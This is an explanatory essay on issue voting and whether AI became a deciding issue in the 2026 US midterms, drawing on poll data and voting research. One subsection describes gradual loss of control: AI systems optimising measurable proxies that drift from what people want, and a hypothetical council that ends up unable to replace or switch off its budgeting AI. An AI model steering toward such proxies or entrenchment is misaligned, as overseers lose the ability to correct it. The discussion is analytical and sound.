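# Technology policy and AI risk as issues on which people vote

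## How an issue comes to decide votes

Most voters in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 think artificial intelligence (AI) does more harm than good, according to the exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Yet in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* survey that September, only 1% of Americans gave an answer about computers or technology when asked to name the country's main problem in their own words.

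People don't necessarily vote on the issues they have views about. Political scientists use the term issue voting for choosing a candidate because of that candidate's stand or record on a particular issue. People also vote out of loyalty to a party, because they like or distrust a candidate, or to punish whoever holds office. Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term and fill the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state offices. Voters often use them to judge the president. In 2026, roughly six in ten voters told CBS News (2026) that Donald Trump was a factor in their vote for the House.

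AI is also complicated because it is several issues: data centres (warehouses of computers that run AI systems), the electricity they use, the jobs that AI may replace, and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems altogether. A person can have firm opinions on all of these without basing their vote on any of them.

### Opinion, strength of feeling and salience

An opinion has a direction, such as for or against stricter rules on AI. Strength of feeling is how much a person cares about the issue, and salience is how much weight they give it when deciding how to vote. For example, a woman might want the government to regulate AI companies and get angry whenever the subject comes up, but have based her vote on abortion in every election. She has a clear opinion and strong feelings about AI, but the issue has almost no salience for her.

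Pollsters can measure opinion and feeling much more easily than salience. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October, half said they were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. About as many were very concerned about people being unable to find work (48%), far fewer about the stock market (21%), and far more about gas and energy prices (74%). But respondents could say they were very concerned about every item on the list, so their answers don't show how much AI would weigh against their other concerns when they have only one choice for each office on the ballot.

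Strong feeling about an issue is somewhat related to its salience. For *Issue Voting*, Meier and Campbell (1979) interviewed registered voters around Syracuse, New York, three times during the 1972 presidential campaign. They asked how good or bad people thought each of eleven policies was, and separately how important each issue was to them. The correlation between the intensity of an attitude and the importance of the issue averaged .29, so one accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. Meier and Campbell reasonably took this as a sign that the two measures overlap, and noise in answers on seven-point scales lowers any correlation. Even so, how strongly people say they feel about an issue is a weak basis for inferring its salience.

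Asking people directly which issues are important to them also probably overstates how many they vote on. The average person in the Syracuse panel rated between eight and nine of the eleven issues as important.

### Three conditions for issue voting

The classic account of how an issue gets from a person's head to her ballot comes from Campbell, Converse and colleagues (1960), in *The American Voter*. (This is Angus Campbell; Meier's co-author is James Campbell.) On their account an issue can sway someone's vote only if three things hold:

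1. She knows of the issue and has some view on it.
2. She cares about it at least a little.
3. She sees a party difference, meaning that one party looks closer to her own view than the other does.

Because all three conditions must hold, each one reduces the number of voters left by the previous one. Suppose 80% of voters know of an issue, half of those care about it, and half of those who care see a difference between the parties. Then only 20% of the electorate could vote on the issue, and many of them will base their vote on something else.

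The book drew on the University of Michigan's surveys of the 1952 and 1956 elections. The university's Institute for Social Research lists among its lasting claims that the average voter was surprisingly unsophisticated, and that party identification, a person's durable sense of belonging to a party, was central to the vote. Jacoby (2010), in a handbook chapter also called *The American Voter*, describes a general consensus since then that the variables that matter most are party identification, attitudes on issues and evaluations of the candidates. So even an issue that meets all three conditions has to compete with party identification and opinions of the candidates.

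The party difference is easy to overlook because it depends on politicians as much as on voters. Someone who is very worried about AI but thinks Democrats and Republicans would handle it the same way can't use that worry to choose between them. This obstacle has shrunk for the issues that usually top the polls. Gallup also asks people which party could better handle the problem they have just named, and the share who picked neither fell from 46% in September 1978 to 21% in September 2025. Some of the drop probably comes from people who now name their own party automatically. The parties have also fought for decades over the problems in question, such as inflation and immigration, and a newer issue lacks that history.

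Meier and Campbell made the conditions stricter. They required the candidates to differ on the issue and the voter to perceive their positions correctly, since a voter who wants tougher rules but confuses the candidates' positions may choose the wrong one. They also required the vote to match the voter's preference on the issue, and the preference to have come first. This last condition matters because a voter who already backs a candidate may adopt that candidate's views, on AI as on other issues. A later survey will then show that opinion and vote agree, even though the issue did not affect the vote.

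The Syracuse data show how hard it is to rule out that people choose a candidate first and then adopt the candidate's views. By November 86% of the respondents were voting in line with their issue preferences, which suggests issue voting. But Meier and Campbell could follow the same people over time, and in all three pairings of interviews, earlier vote intentions predicted later issue preferences better than earlier issue preferences predicted later vote intentions. Taken at face value, this means people were mostly fitting their views to their candidate. Meier and Campbell suggested another explanation, which is that people who chose on the issues in July and then kept learning about their candidate would produce the same pattern. Most of the panel had decided before the first interview in September, so they looked at those who were still undecided then. Of these, 55% went on to vote as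 their September issue preferences implied, 30% voted the other way and 15% did not vote. About 65% of those who voted therefore followed their issue preferences, which is better than chance but leaves the question largely open.

Even in a year they considered perhaps the most issue-centred in recent history, their final estimate of the share of people who cast something like an issue vote ranged from about one in five, on a strict reading of the conditions, to about three in five, on a lenient one.

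### A model of the choice

A little arithmetic helps to keep these ingredients apart. Put the voter and the candidates on a ten-point scale for each issue. On AI, 1 might stand for no regulation at all and 10 for the strictest. The appeal of a candidate to a voter is then

appeal = − Σ *w* × (*v* − *c*)² + *p*

where *v* is the voter's position on an issue, *c* is the candidate's position as the voter sees it, and *w* is the weight of the issue, which is its salience. The sign Σ means that one adds up over all the issues. The last term, *p*, is the voter's attachment to the candidate's party. The minus sign makes distance a cost, and squaring it makes large disagreements hurt much more than small ones: a candidate five points away loses twenty-five times as much as a candidate one point away. The voter picks whoever has the higher total.

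Now suppose a voter stands at 8 on AI, candidate A at 7 and candidate B at 3, but the voter belongs to B's party, and that attachment is worth 1.0. The squared distances are 1 for A and 25 for B, a difference of 24. If AI has a weight of 0.01, A gains 24 × 0.01 = 0.24 from the issue. This is less than 1.0, so the voter still chooses B despite preferring A's policy on AI. If the weight is 0.05, A gains 1.2 and wins the vote. The voter switches to A once the weight exceeds 1/24, or about 0.042.

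The weights are made up, and only their size relative to the party attachment matters. Varying the numbers one at a time is still useful.

| What changes | Weight | Voter | A | B | A's advantage on AI | Vote goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.01 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.24 | B |
| The issue weighs more | 0.05 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.20 | A |
| The opinion becomes extreme | 0.01 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.40 | B |
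| The candidates move closer together | 0.05 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.25 | B |
| The candidates agree | any | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | B |

In the row with the extreme opinion, which is the one to compare with the polls, the voter is at 10, as hostile to unregulated AI as the scale allows, and she still votes for B. Raising the weight she gives the issue does change her vote. Weights can rise without any change of opinion when events, news coverage or campaigns bring an issue to mind, which political scientists call priming. But if the two candidates hold the same position on the issue, priming has no effect on the vote, because the weight is multiplied by a difference of zero.

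Other issues can also keep AI from deciding a vote. Say the AI weight is 0.05, so that the voter is about to defect to A, and then taxes come up. On taxes she stands at 4, candidate A at 7 and B at 3, and the weight is again 0.05. The squared distance is 9 to A and 1 to B, so taxes reduce A's total advantage by 0.4, from 1.2 to 0.8. She goes back to her party, although her views on AI haven't changed.

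Each of the three conditions corresponds to a term in the formula. Someone who has never heard of the issue has no *v*, someone who does not care about it has a *w* of zero, and someone who sees no difference between the parties on it has the same *c* for both candidates.

Nobody can observe *w* directly, and there is some evidence against giving it a separate term. Meier and Campbell based their measure on a formula from the psychologist Martin Fishbein, which multiplies how likely a voter thinks it is that a candidate holds a position by how much she likes that position, with no separate weight. They report that Fishbein tried including salience and dropped it when it failed to improve his predictions. Strength of feeling may already capture some of what the weight is meant to measure, or people may be bad at reporting their own weights. The distance model also covers only the choice between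 two candidates, and leaves out whether the voter turns up, gives money or knocks on doors.

### Issue publics

This section has so far described a single voter. In a real electorate, voters differ enormously in how much weight they give an issue, which changes what an average means.

Suppose voters are all like the one in the example, except in the weight they give AI, which averages 0.014. If they all give it that weight, candidate A gains about 0.34 with each of them but wins over nobody. If nine in ten give it a weight of 0.01 and the tenth gives it 0.05, the average is still 0.014, but a tenth of B's supporters switch to A. A poll that reported only the average would give the same result for both electorates.

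Philip Converse, who co-wrote *The American Voter*, introduced the term "issue public" in 1964 for the small group of people who care strongly about one issue and follow it. The social psychologist Jon Krosnick developed the idea in his 1990 article "Government Policy and Citizen Passion", identifying members of an issue public by how important the issue was to them personally. In his account, the electorate is made up of many such groups, most of them small. Their members hold steadier views on their own issue than other people do, and those views have more influence on whom they support. Although *The American Voter* described citizens as largely inattentive, the two accounts are compatible, because a person can ignore nearly all of politics and still follow one issue closely.

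Meier and Campbell measured the size of issue publics. They counted a person in an issue public if she rated the issue as important, stayed on the same side of it between interviews, knew where both candidates stood and saw at least a small difference between them. On the average issue, 21.2% of the panel qualified, with a range from 6.8% for political corruption to 36.8% for withdrawal from Vietnam. About four in five people belonged to at least one issue public, and the typical person belonged to two or three.

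The average fell to 2.7% when Meier and Campbell counted only people who gave the issue the highest importance rating, barely changed their views, were certain where the candidates stood and saw them on opposite sides. Vietnam, the biggest issue of the campaign, had the highest figure, but it was only 11.7% even though the war was still going on and the candidates openly disagreed about it. Expecting a third of the electorate to be AI voters by this strict test means expecting nearly three times the share found for Vietnam in Syracuse in 1972.

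### Easy, hard and valence issues

Voting on some issues takes much less effort than voting on others. "The Two Faces of Issue Voting", a 1980 article by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, distinguishes easy issues from hard ones. An easy issue is symbolic rather than technical, concerns the ends of policy rather than the means, and has been around for a long time. People respond to it from the gut. A hard issue requires reasoning about which means will lead to which ends. The article's example of an easy issue was racial desegregation, and its example of a hard one was how to get out of Vietnam, since by 1972 nearly everyone wanted the war over and the argument was about how to end it.

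Carmines and Stimson found that people who voted on the easy issue were no more politically sophisticated than people who did not vote on issues at all, but that voting on the hard issue did take sophistication. So an easy issue can affect votes across the whole electorate, while a hard one mostly affects the votes of people who already follow politics. AI raises both kinds of issue. Whether to allow a data centre near one's home is close to an easy issue, while the question of which tests a company should have to run before releasing a new AI system is among the hardest.

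Voters also seem to give more weight to problems they feel directly, so a problem that is large, well known and growing can still carry little weight. *Poll: Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns* (Rowland, 2026) reports an October survey in which 2,527 registered voters picked their top three issues from a list of 21. Inflation made the top three for 46%, and the national debt and government spending for 13%, in a year when the federal government ran a deficit of $2 trillion. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion at the American Enterprise Institute since the 1970s, told Rowland that everybody feels prices at once, while the debt is an abstraction that people don't think about in their daily lives. The survey used an opt-in panel and a fixed list, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by these limitations.

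Donald Stokes, another of the Michigan authors, objected to models that place voters and parties along a line, because on some issues everybody wants the same thing. His 1963 article "Spatial Models of Party Competition" distinguishes position issues, such as how high taxes should be, on which people want different things, from valence issues, on which they agree about the goal and parties compete over who can deliver it. Stokes's example of a valence issue was corruption in the 1952 election, which no party supported. In November 2026, about nine in ten voters told CBS News that government corruption was a major factor in their vote, and again no candidate campaigned in favour of it.

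The distance model as it stands doesn't work for valence issues. If both candidates are at 10 on honest government, the distances cancel and the issue contributes nothing, even if the voter believes one of them is corrupt. The model needs an added term for competence or trust, equal to the weight of the issue times how good a job the voter expects the candidate to do. Valence issues can favour one side heavily. In the 2026 exit poll, people voting for Democrats were the ones who called corruption crucial.

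But the voter still has to see a difference in ability or character, which may be harder to see than a difference in policy. In Syracuse in 1972, the year of the Watergate break-in, corruption had the smallest issue public of the eleven issues. Meier and Campbell describe Nixon's stand on corruption as ambiguous, which probably made it harder for people to meet the condition of knowing where both candidates stood.

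A valence issue, where everyone shares the same goal, can also become a position issue once one party proposes a particular remedy and the other opposes it. The broad goal of keeping AI systems under human control is a valence issue, but it becomes a hard position issue as soon as someone writes a bill.

### What gradual loss of control means

Gradual loss of control is a slow transfer of decisions and influence from people to AI systems, with no single moment of takeover, until people can no longer correct the course. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, described one route in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". Institutions hand more and more work to systems that are very good at improving whatever people can measure, and the measures drift away from what people wanted. Reported crime falls, for instance, while actual crime does not.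 Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society through ordinary incentives, without a sudden leap in what AI can do and without openly hostile AI systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes a risk that involves many AI systems and no single defining event, but in its account the accumulated weakness leads to catastrophe only when a critical event triggers it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. In a hypothetical example, a county council buys an AI system to draft its budget. The drafts are good, and after a few years the councillors stop changing them. The finance staff retire and the council does not replace them. Local firms have also replaced most of their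 staff with AI, so most of the county's revenue now comes from businesses that employ hardly anyone, and the system learns to favour those businesses. After fifteen years, the councillors still vote on the budget every spring, but nobody on the council or its staff could write a different one, and switching the system off would stop the payroll. Every step saved money, and no candidate in any election during those years proposed giving up control.

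## The case that few issues decide elections and AI is not one of them

The sceptical view of AI as a voting issue rests mostly on how people vote, and very little on AI itself. Most votes follow from party loyalty and a general judgement of whoever is in power. That leaves few votes that any single policy could change, and a new, technical issue has to compete with older ones for those votes.

### Party loyalty and the president

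In exit polls for the 2020 presidential election, about 94% of Democrats voted for Joe Biden and about 94% of Republicans for Donald Trump. Most independents also lean towards one party and usually vote for it. "The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, pooled 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters but not others. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. It did find an effect where a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters, an exception that could matter for AI.

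In midterm elections, votes mostly swing against the president's party. It lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022. *Follow the Leader?*, a 1998 paper on congressional voting, describes this punishment of an unpopular president's party as among the most firmly established facts of electoral politics. The 2026 campaign fitted the pattern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll summarized in *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 48% of people who had voted or planned to said their ballot was a vote against Trump, 25% said it was a vote for him, and 25% said he was not a factor.

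The 1998 paper argues that citizens use congressional elections to judge the president's policies, so a vote against Trump may have been about tariffs, the war with Iran or, conceivably, his refusal to restrain AI companies. But AI would then be only one issue in a broad judgement, and most of the others are better known.

AI could also affect votes through people's own finances, if they lose their jobs to it and punish the government, but the evidence on blame suggests that this effect would be weak. *When the Pound in People's Pocket Matters* (Tilley, Neundorf and Hobolt, 2018) used British panel data, which follow the same people over time, and found that changes in personal finances affected support for the government more when people could trace them directly to government policy. A cut in a welfare benefit is easy to trace to the government, but a bookkeeper whose firm replaces her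 with software will probably blame the firm first, and perhaps the software company after that.

### Switching candidates or switching opinions

Meier and Campbell could not fully separate Syracuse voters who chose a candidate for his views from those who took their views from a candidate. Gabriel Lenz's book *Follow the Leader?* (2012), which shares only its title with the 1998 paper, focuses on this problem. Lenz looked for panel surveys that had interviewed the same people before and after an issue became prominent. The first interview shows what each person thought of the issue before the campaigns said much about it, and which candidate they preferred. If the issue then changes votes, people should move towards the candidate who already agreed with them, but if they are following their candidate, they should change their opinion instead.

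A made-up example shows why the early interview is essential. Take 200 voters, half of them for candidate A, who wants strict rules on AI, and half for candidate B, who opposes them. In each camp 60 people favour strict rules and 40 don't, so opinion and vote are unrelated. Then the candidates spend the autumn arguing about AI, and by November 160 of the 200 have an opinion that matches their candidate's. They could have got there in two ways:

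| | Favour rules, vote A | Favour rules, vote B | Oppose rules, vote A | Oppose rules, vote B | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| After, if people switch candidates | 96 | 24 | 16 | 64 | 112 |
| After, if people switch opinions | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A poll taken only in November finds the same 80% agreement between opinion and vote whether people switched candidates to match their opinions or switched opinions to match their candidates. But A wins by 12 percentage points if they switched candidates, while the race is still tied if they switched opinions.

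One of Lenz's main cases is the US presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush proposed to let workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore attacked the plan. During the campaign, people's opinions of the plan came to match their choice of candidate more closely. Earlier interviews with the same people show that many who learned where the candidates stood had adopted the position of the one they already supported. Few had moved towards the candidate who shared their original opinion, as they would have if they were voting on the issue. Lenz found much the same on most of the other policy issues he examined, some of them outside the United States.

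He did find that voters respond to how well politicians do the job. According to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), the University of California's announcement of the book, people judge presidential candidates on performance even when the candidates' policies run against their own views. On this evidence, a government would lose much more support if voters saw it mishandle AI than if they disagreed with its AI policy.

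Lenz's panels cover months or a few years, so they can't detect people who drift from one party to another over decades because of what the parties stand for. In "Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions" (2015), Michael Tesler also argues that people readily change loosely held opinions to match a candidate's, but that attitudes formed early in life, such as those about race and religion, do begin to influence votes when campaigns bring them up. Most people's opinions about AI are only a few years old, so by Tesler's account they are the kind that people readily change. If the parties took clear opposing stands on AI, many voters would probably adopt their own party's position.

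### Loyalty to groups

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that policy opinions give way so easily because people pick up many of them from the party they support. In their account, people choose that party because it seems to be for those who share their religion, race, region, class or other social identity, not because it matches policy views they already held. In 1960, for instance, Catholics swung heavily towards John F. Kennedy, who would become the first Catholic president, and many Protestant Democrats swung away from him, although his policy differences with Richard Nixon had little to do with religion.

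Achen and Bartels also doubt that voters judge governments carefully. They find that presidents benefit from income growth in the months before an election and get little credit for growth earlier in the term. Their most famous claim is that shark attacks on the New Jersey shore in 1916 reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote share by about three percentage points in the beach counties, even though he could not have prevented them.

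Anthony Fowler has been among the most persistent critics. He and Andrew Hall collected data on fatal shark attacks across US history and found little sign that they generally hurt presidents, which makes the New Jersey result look like a coincidence. His broader reply, "Partisan Intoxication or Policy Voting?" (2020), concerns group loyalty. A woman who always votes Republican because she wants lower taxes has the same voting record as one who does so out of blind loyalty, so we can't tell from stable party voting which is typical. Fowler reviewed tests that try to separate party from policy and concluded that the case for policy voting is much better than most political scientists assume.

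Fowler may well be right, but his argument does less than one might expect to show that AI could change votes. The woman in his example is choosing between two packages of policies. She has presumably lived with the Republican package for years, and disliking one item in it gives her little reason to switch to the Democratic one when she is unsure what either party would do about AI. Fowler can therefore disagree with Achen and Bartels about why people stay with their party, and all three can still expect few to leave over AI.

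### How far a small issue can move a result

Suppose that 10% of voters put an issue first, which would be a very high share for AI, and that one in ten of them would cross party lines because of it. These voters make up 1% of the electorate. If 70% of them go to one party and 30% to the other, the first party gains 0.7% of the electorate and loses 0.3%, a net gain of 0.4%. Each voter who switches takes a vote from one party and adds one to the other, so the margin between the parties changes by 0.8 percentage points.

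As a formula,

change in margin = 2 × *s* × *d* × (2*r* − 1)

where *s* is the share of voters who put the issue first, *d* is the share of those who cross party lines and *r* is the share of the crossers who go to the party that gains. In the example this is 2 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.008. The result is sensitive to all three numbers.

| Put the issue first | Cross party lines | Split of the crossers | Net movement | Change in margin |
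|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 70–30 | 0.4% | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 90–10 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 1 in 4 | 70–30 | 1.0% | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 50–50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 70–30 | 0.04% | 0.08 points |

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the starting figure of 10% is too high for AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as the top issue in their decision, 26% named democratic norms and 13% named immigration. The remaining 13% covers every other issue and people who gave no answer. The bottom row of the table starts from 1% instead, the share who gave Gallup a computer or technology answer in September, and shows almost no effect.

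The 70–30 split also looks optimistic, because it requires one party to be the obvious choice for people worried about AI. In a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey of adults, 22% favoured the Democrats' policies on AI, 23% favoured the Republicans' and 51% favoured neither. On the environment and climate, the Democrats led by 44% to 30%. If voters who cross party lines over AI split as evenly as these answers suggest, their votes would almost completely cancel out, however many there were.

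Still, 0.8 points can be enough to decide an election. In 2020 Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than that, and without those three states he would have tied with Trump in the Electoral College, which formally chooses the president. A sceptic can reply that in an election so close, every issue that moved a few thousand votes was decisive, so being decisive is little evidence that an issue is important. In most House elections the winner finishes more than ten points ahead, and an issue with such a small effect can't change the result.

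The arithmetic leaves out two ways an issue can matter. A voter who stays home in disgust changes the margin by one vote, half as much as a voter who switches. And someone who puts the economy first may still give AI a little weight, which could be enough to change her vote if she was nearly undecided. This second effect could be large, and climate change is the best issue to study for evidence of it.

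### Climate change as a parallel

Climate change resembles AI as a political issue because it is technical, gets worse gradually, and worries many people who haven't been harmed by it personally. Nuclear power is a less exact parallel because single accidents made its dangers visible. Gallup first asked Americans how much they worried about global warming in 1989, and in most of its surveys since then more than half have said a great deal or a fair amount.

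Despite this worry, climate has never ranked high among the issues people say they vote on. It came second from last among the 12 issues Gallup (2018) listed before that year's midterms. In October 2022, 26% of registered voters rated it extremely important to their vote, the lowest figure for any issue listed, according to Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2022). When Gallup asked people in 2023 and 2024 to name the country's main problem in their own words, fewer than 5% said climate change, according to Burgess (2024).

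Before the 2026 midterms, Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters by telephone from 1 to 19 October and asked how important each of 11 issues was to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the list. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, 50% called the economy extremely important, 50% healthcare and 47% the war, while climate change again came last, at 29%. Its three-point rise since 2022 may be noise, since the margin of error is about four percentage points.

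Gallup may not have asked about AI at all. The accounts in UA.News and in Ekonomist's Turkish report *Seçimlerin kaderini ekonomi, İran savaşı ve sağlık hizmetleri belirleyecek* identify eight of the 11 issues: the economy, healthcare, the war, gas prices (42%), immigration (about 40%), abortion (38%), crime and climate change. If AI was one of the other three, at least 29% of voters must have called it extremely important, because climate change ranked last, at 29%. The list is therefore not proof that voters ignore AI.

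In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI ranked 11th of 16 issues and climate ranked 13th.

| Share of registered voters who call the issue very important to their vote | All | Republican candidates' supporters | Democratic candidates' supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% | 34% | 54% |
| Environment and climate policy | 41% | 15% | 66% |

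Overall concern about AI is similar to concern about climate, but it is spread much more evenly across the parties. People who care about climate are mostly Democrats already, so a Democratic candidate can't win them over from the Republicans. About a third of Republican supporters call AI very important. The parallel between the two issues is weakest here, because a Democratic candidate with a popular position on AI would have more Republicans to appeal to than one with a popular position on climate. But Lenz's evidence suggests that many of these Republicans would change their minds about AI rather than change their vote.

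Even a large advantage on a minor issue may do little to help a candidate win. Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election even though voters had preferred her to Trump on climate change by 26 points, according to the Gallup figures in The Cattle Range's *Republican and Democratic Voters' Top Five Voting Issues* (2024). They preferred Trump on the economy by 54% to 45%, and the economy was the only one of 22 issues that a majority called extremely important.

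Sceptics can point to gun policy as evidence that even if a disaster pushed AI up voters' list of priorities, it might not stay there until an election. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote, level with the economy at the top. Gallup (2022) found that by October, with the midterms still ahead, the figure had fallen by 17 points. Congress had passed a gun law in between, which may have made the problem seem less urgent.

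### Did climate opinion help to elect Biden?

*Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections*, a University of Colorado study by Burgess, Suarez, Dancer and colleagues (2024), suggests that issues near the bottom of these lists can affect elections. It estimates that opinion on climate change lost Republicans three to four points in 2020, which would have been enough to change the result.

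The study uses the Voter Study Group's 2016 and 2020 voter surveys, which covered 22 issues. The group is a nonpartisan research project. The study estimates how strongly a person's view of climate change predicts their vote after controlling for demographic and other differences. In 2020, 67% of voters rated climate change somewhat or very important, and 77% of those voters supported Biden. According to the passage that The Jerusalem Post quotes, Biden led Trump by 75 points among voters who called it very important, and by 72 points among independents in that group.

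An effect of this size is arithmetically possible. A three-point change in the margin requires a net 1.5% of all voters to switch. If 67% of voters think an issue is at least somewhat important, only about one in 45 of them has to switch. An issue that matters a little to most people, and on which one party has a big advantage, can therefore move more votes than one that a few people put first. Neither rankings of top issues nor the small-issue arithmetic accounts for this.

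It is harder to establish whether climate opinion influenced those votes. Multiplying 67% by 77% gives about 52% of the electorate, and Biden won 51.3% of the national vote. A survey never matches the official count exactly, but these figures imply that almost everyone who voted for Biden rated climate change as important. The rating therefore does little to distinguish people the issue won over from people who would have voted for him anyway.

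Statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of climate concern from that of party loyalty. A lifelong Democrat may worry about climate change because Democratic politicians talk about it, a pattern Lenz found elsewhere. Leaving party loyalty out of the analysis therefore overstates climate's effect on votes, but including it understates the effect, because some people became Democrats partly because of the environment. The figure for independents is better evidence, since they are less likely to take their views from a party, but many of them lean towards one.

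A stronger test, using Lenz's method, would take people who felt the same about both parties in 2016 but disagreed about climate change, and check whether the worried ones were more likely to move to Biden by 2020. Climate probably did help Democrats, since they had a clear advantage on an issue that most voters cared about at least a little. But without that test, the estimate of three to four points is less believable, because it may include a good deal of ordinary party loyalty.

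In *US voters' climate change opinions swing elections, analysis finds* (2024), one of the researchers says "we can't say for sure" how such a low-ranked issue could have had this effect, which the article calls a key question for future research. Even if the estimate is right, neither party yet has the advantage on AI that made the climate effect possible, so the weight that many people give AI pushes votes almost equally toward both parties.

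### Who holds this view of AI

Pollsters have come closest to applying the sceptical view to AI directly. Pew Research Center concluded in October 2026 that AI ranks fairly low as an election issue. In February, Rasmussen Reports had asked likely voters for the single most important issue in their decision, and 48% chose the economy while 2% chose climate change (*Midterms 2026*, 2026). The answers Rasmussen published did not include AI.

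Other surveys from the same autumn fit the view less well. Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026) reports that a September Emerson poll found AI regulation among the most important factors in people's votes, alongside the Iran war, jobs and gas prices. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports that about four in ten voters told AP-NORC that new laws on AI should be a high priority for the next Congress. Twice as many said the same of lowering living costs, but the share was no higher for investigating the Trump administration than for AI laws.

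The most influential people who hold the sceptical view work in Congress. In the April survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff named the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living were picked by 93% of them, and AI and data centres by 6%. The parties barely differed on AI, which 7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff picked.

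Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed congressional staff for "Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress" (2019) and found that they often misjudged what their constituents wanted. But what staff believe can affect elections even when it is wrong. A member of Congress whose advisers expect no votes to depend on AI has little reason to take a distinctive position on it. If members of both parties act on the same advice, voters will see no party difference on AI.

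## The case that AI became a voting issue in 2026

Some politicians bet that AI would win votes. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made it central to his re-election campaign. He told Birnbaum and Allison, in *Data centres to deepfakes* (June 2026), that one could hardly invent a better bogeyman. In the same article, Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University called the midterms "the first AI election from a substantive perspective". In a memo, the Alliance for a Better Future also called 2026 the first AI election.

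The results seemed to bear them out. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to NDTV Profit. Carson co-founded Public First, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules on AI, and much of its backing comes from the AI company Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei. It helped Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, the architects of two of the most sweeping state AI laws, win seats in the House. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won decisively, complained of tech titans who build bunkers while warning that their product could cause human extinction.

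Candidates clearly talked about AI, and people spent a lot of money because of it, but that doesn't show that voters chose differently because of it. The phrase "AI election" blurs the two. In March, Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, gave a more careful forecast in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. He expected AI to be "background music", making people more anxious about the economy without dominating the campaign. If he was right, some people who told pollsters that they voted on prices or jobs were partly voting on AI, and a list of top issues would not count them as AI voters.

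### How far AI rose as a priority

Supporters of the claim often cite polls by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, in which the share of people naming AI as a priority rose from 7% to 21%. The 7% figure comes from *Navigator Update* (2025), a survey of about 1,000 registered voters in early December 2025. Respondents could choose up to five of 21 issues as the most important for the president and Congress to focus on.

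The December answers add up to about 454%, so the typical person chose four or five issues, and the average issue got about 22%. At 21% on the same question, AI would be an average issue. It would have ranked 11th of the 21 in December, far behind the leader at 57%. Tripling in less than a year is still a big change, much too big to be sampling error, but the question is about what the government should work on, which is different from salience.

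AI's share is much lower when voters can choose only one issue. For Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), the same pollster interviewed 1,500 likely voters in the most competitive congressional districts between 5 and 14 May and asked them to choose the top priority for Congress. AI got 1%, the same as housing, while government corruption got 15%. So AI may have been gaining ground as a fourth or fifth choice, but hardly at all as a first choice.

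Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) found a similar pattern in March using a maxdiff experiment, in which people see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important. This method forces trade-offs. AI was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked, but still ranked only 30th of 40. Its fast rise is less significant because an issue ranked that low has more room to rise than the cost of living does.

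Opinion of AI was also unstable just before the election. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in the first days of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Among Republicans, net favourability rose by 16 points in that month. Donald Trump had just held a summit with technology executives and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, so Republicans may have been following him, as Lenz's work would predict. However, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit and the order that Trump signed there, so it probably doesn't explain such a large shift. Opinions that can change this much in a month probably don't yet strongly influence how people vote.

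### Why an issue without an owner attracts challengers

Political scientists say a party owns an issue when voters generally trust it more than its rival to handle that issue. In Navigator's October survey, 32% trusted the Democrats on AI, 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans, and 44% trusted neither or were unsure. The share who trusted neither or were unsure was only 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. The Democrats' nine-point lead on AI may be the beginning of ownership. In July, Pew had found the parties practically level, though it asked a different question.

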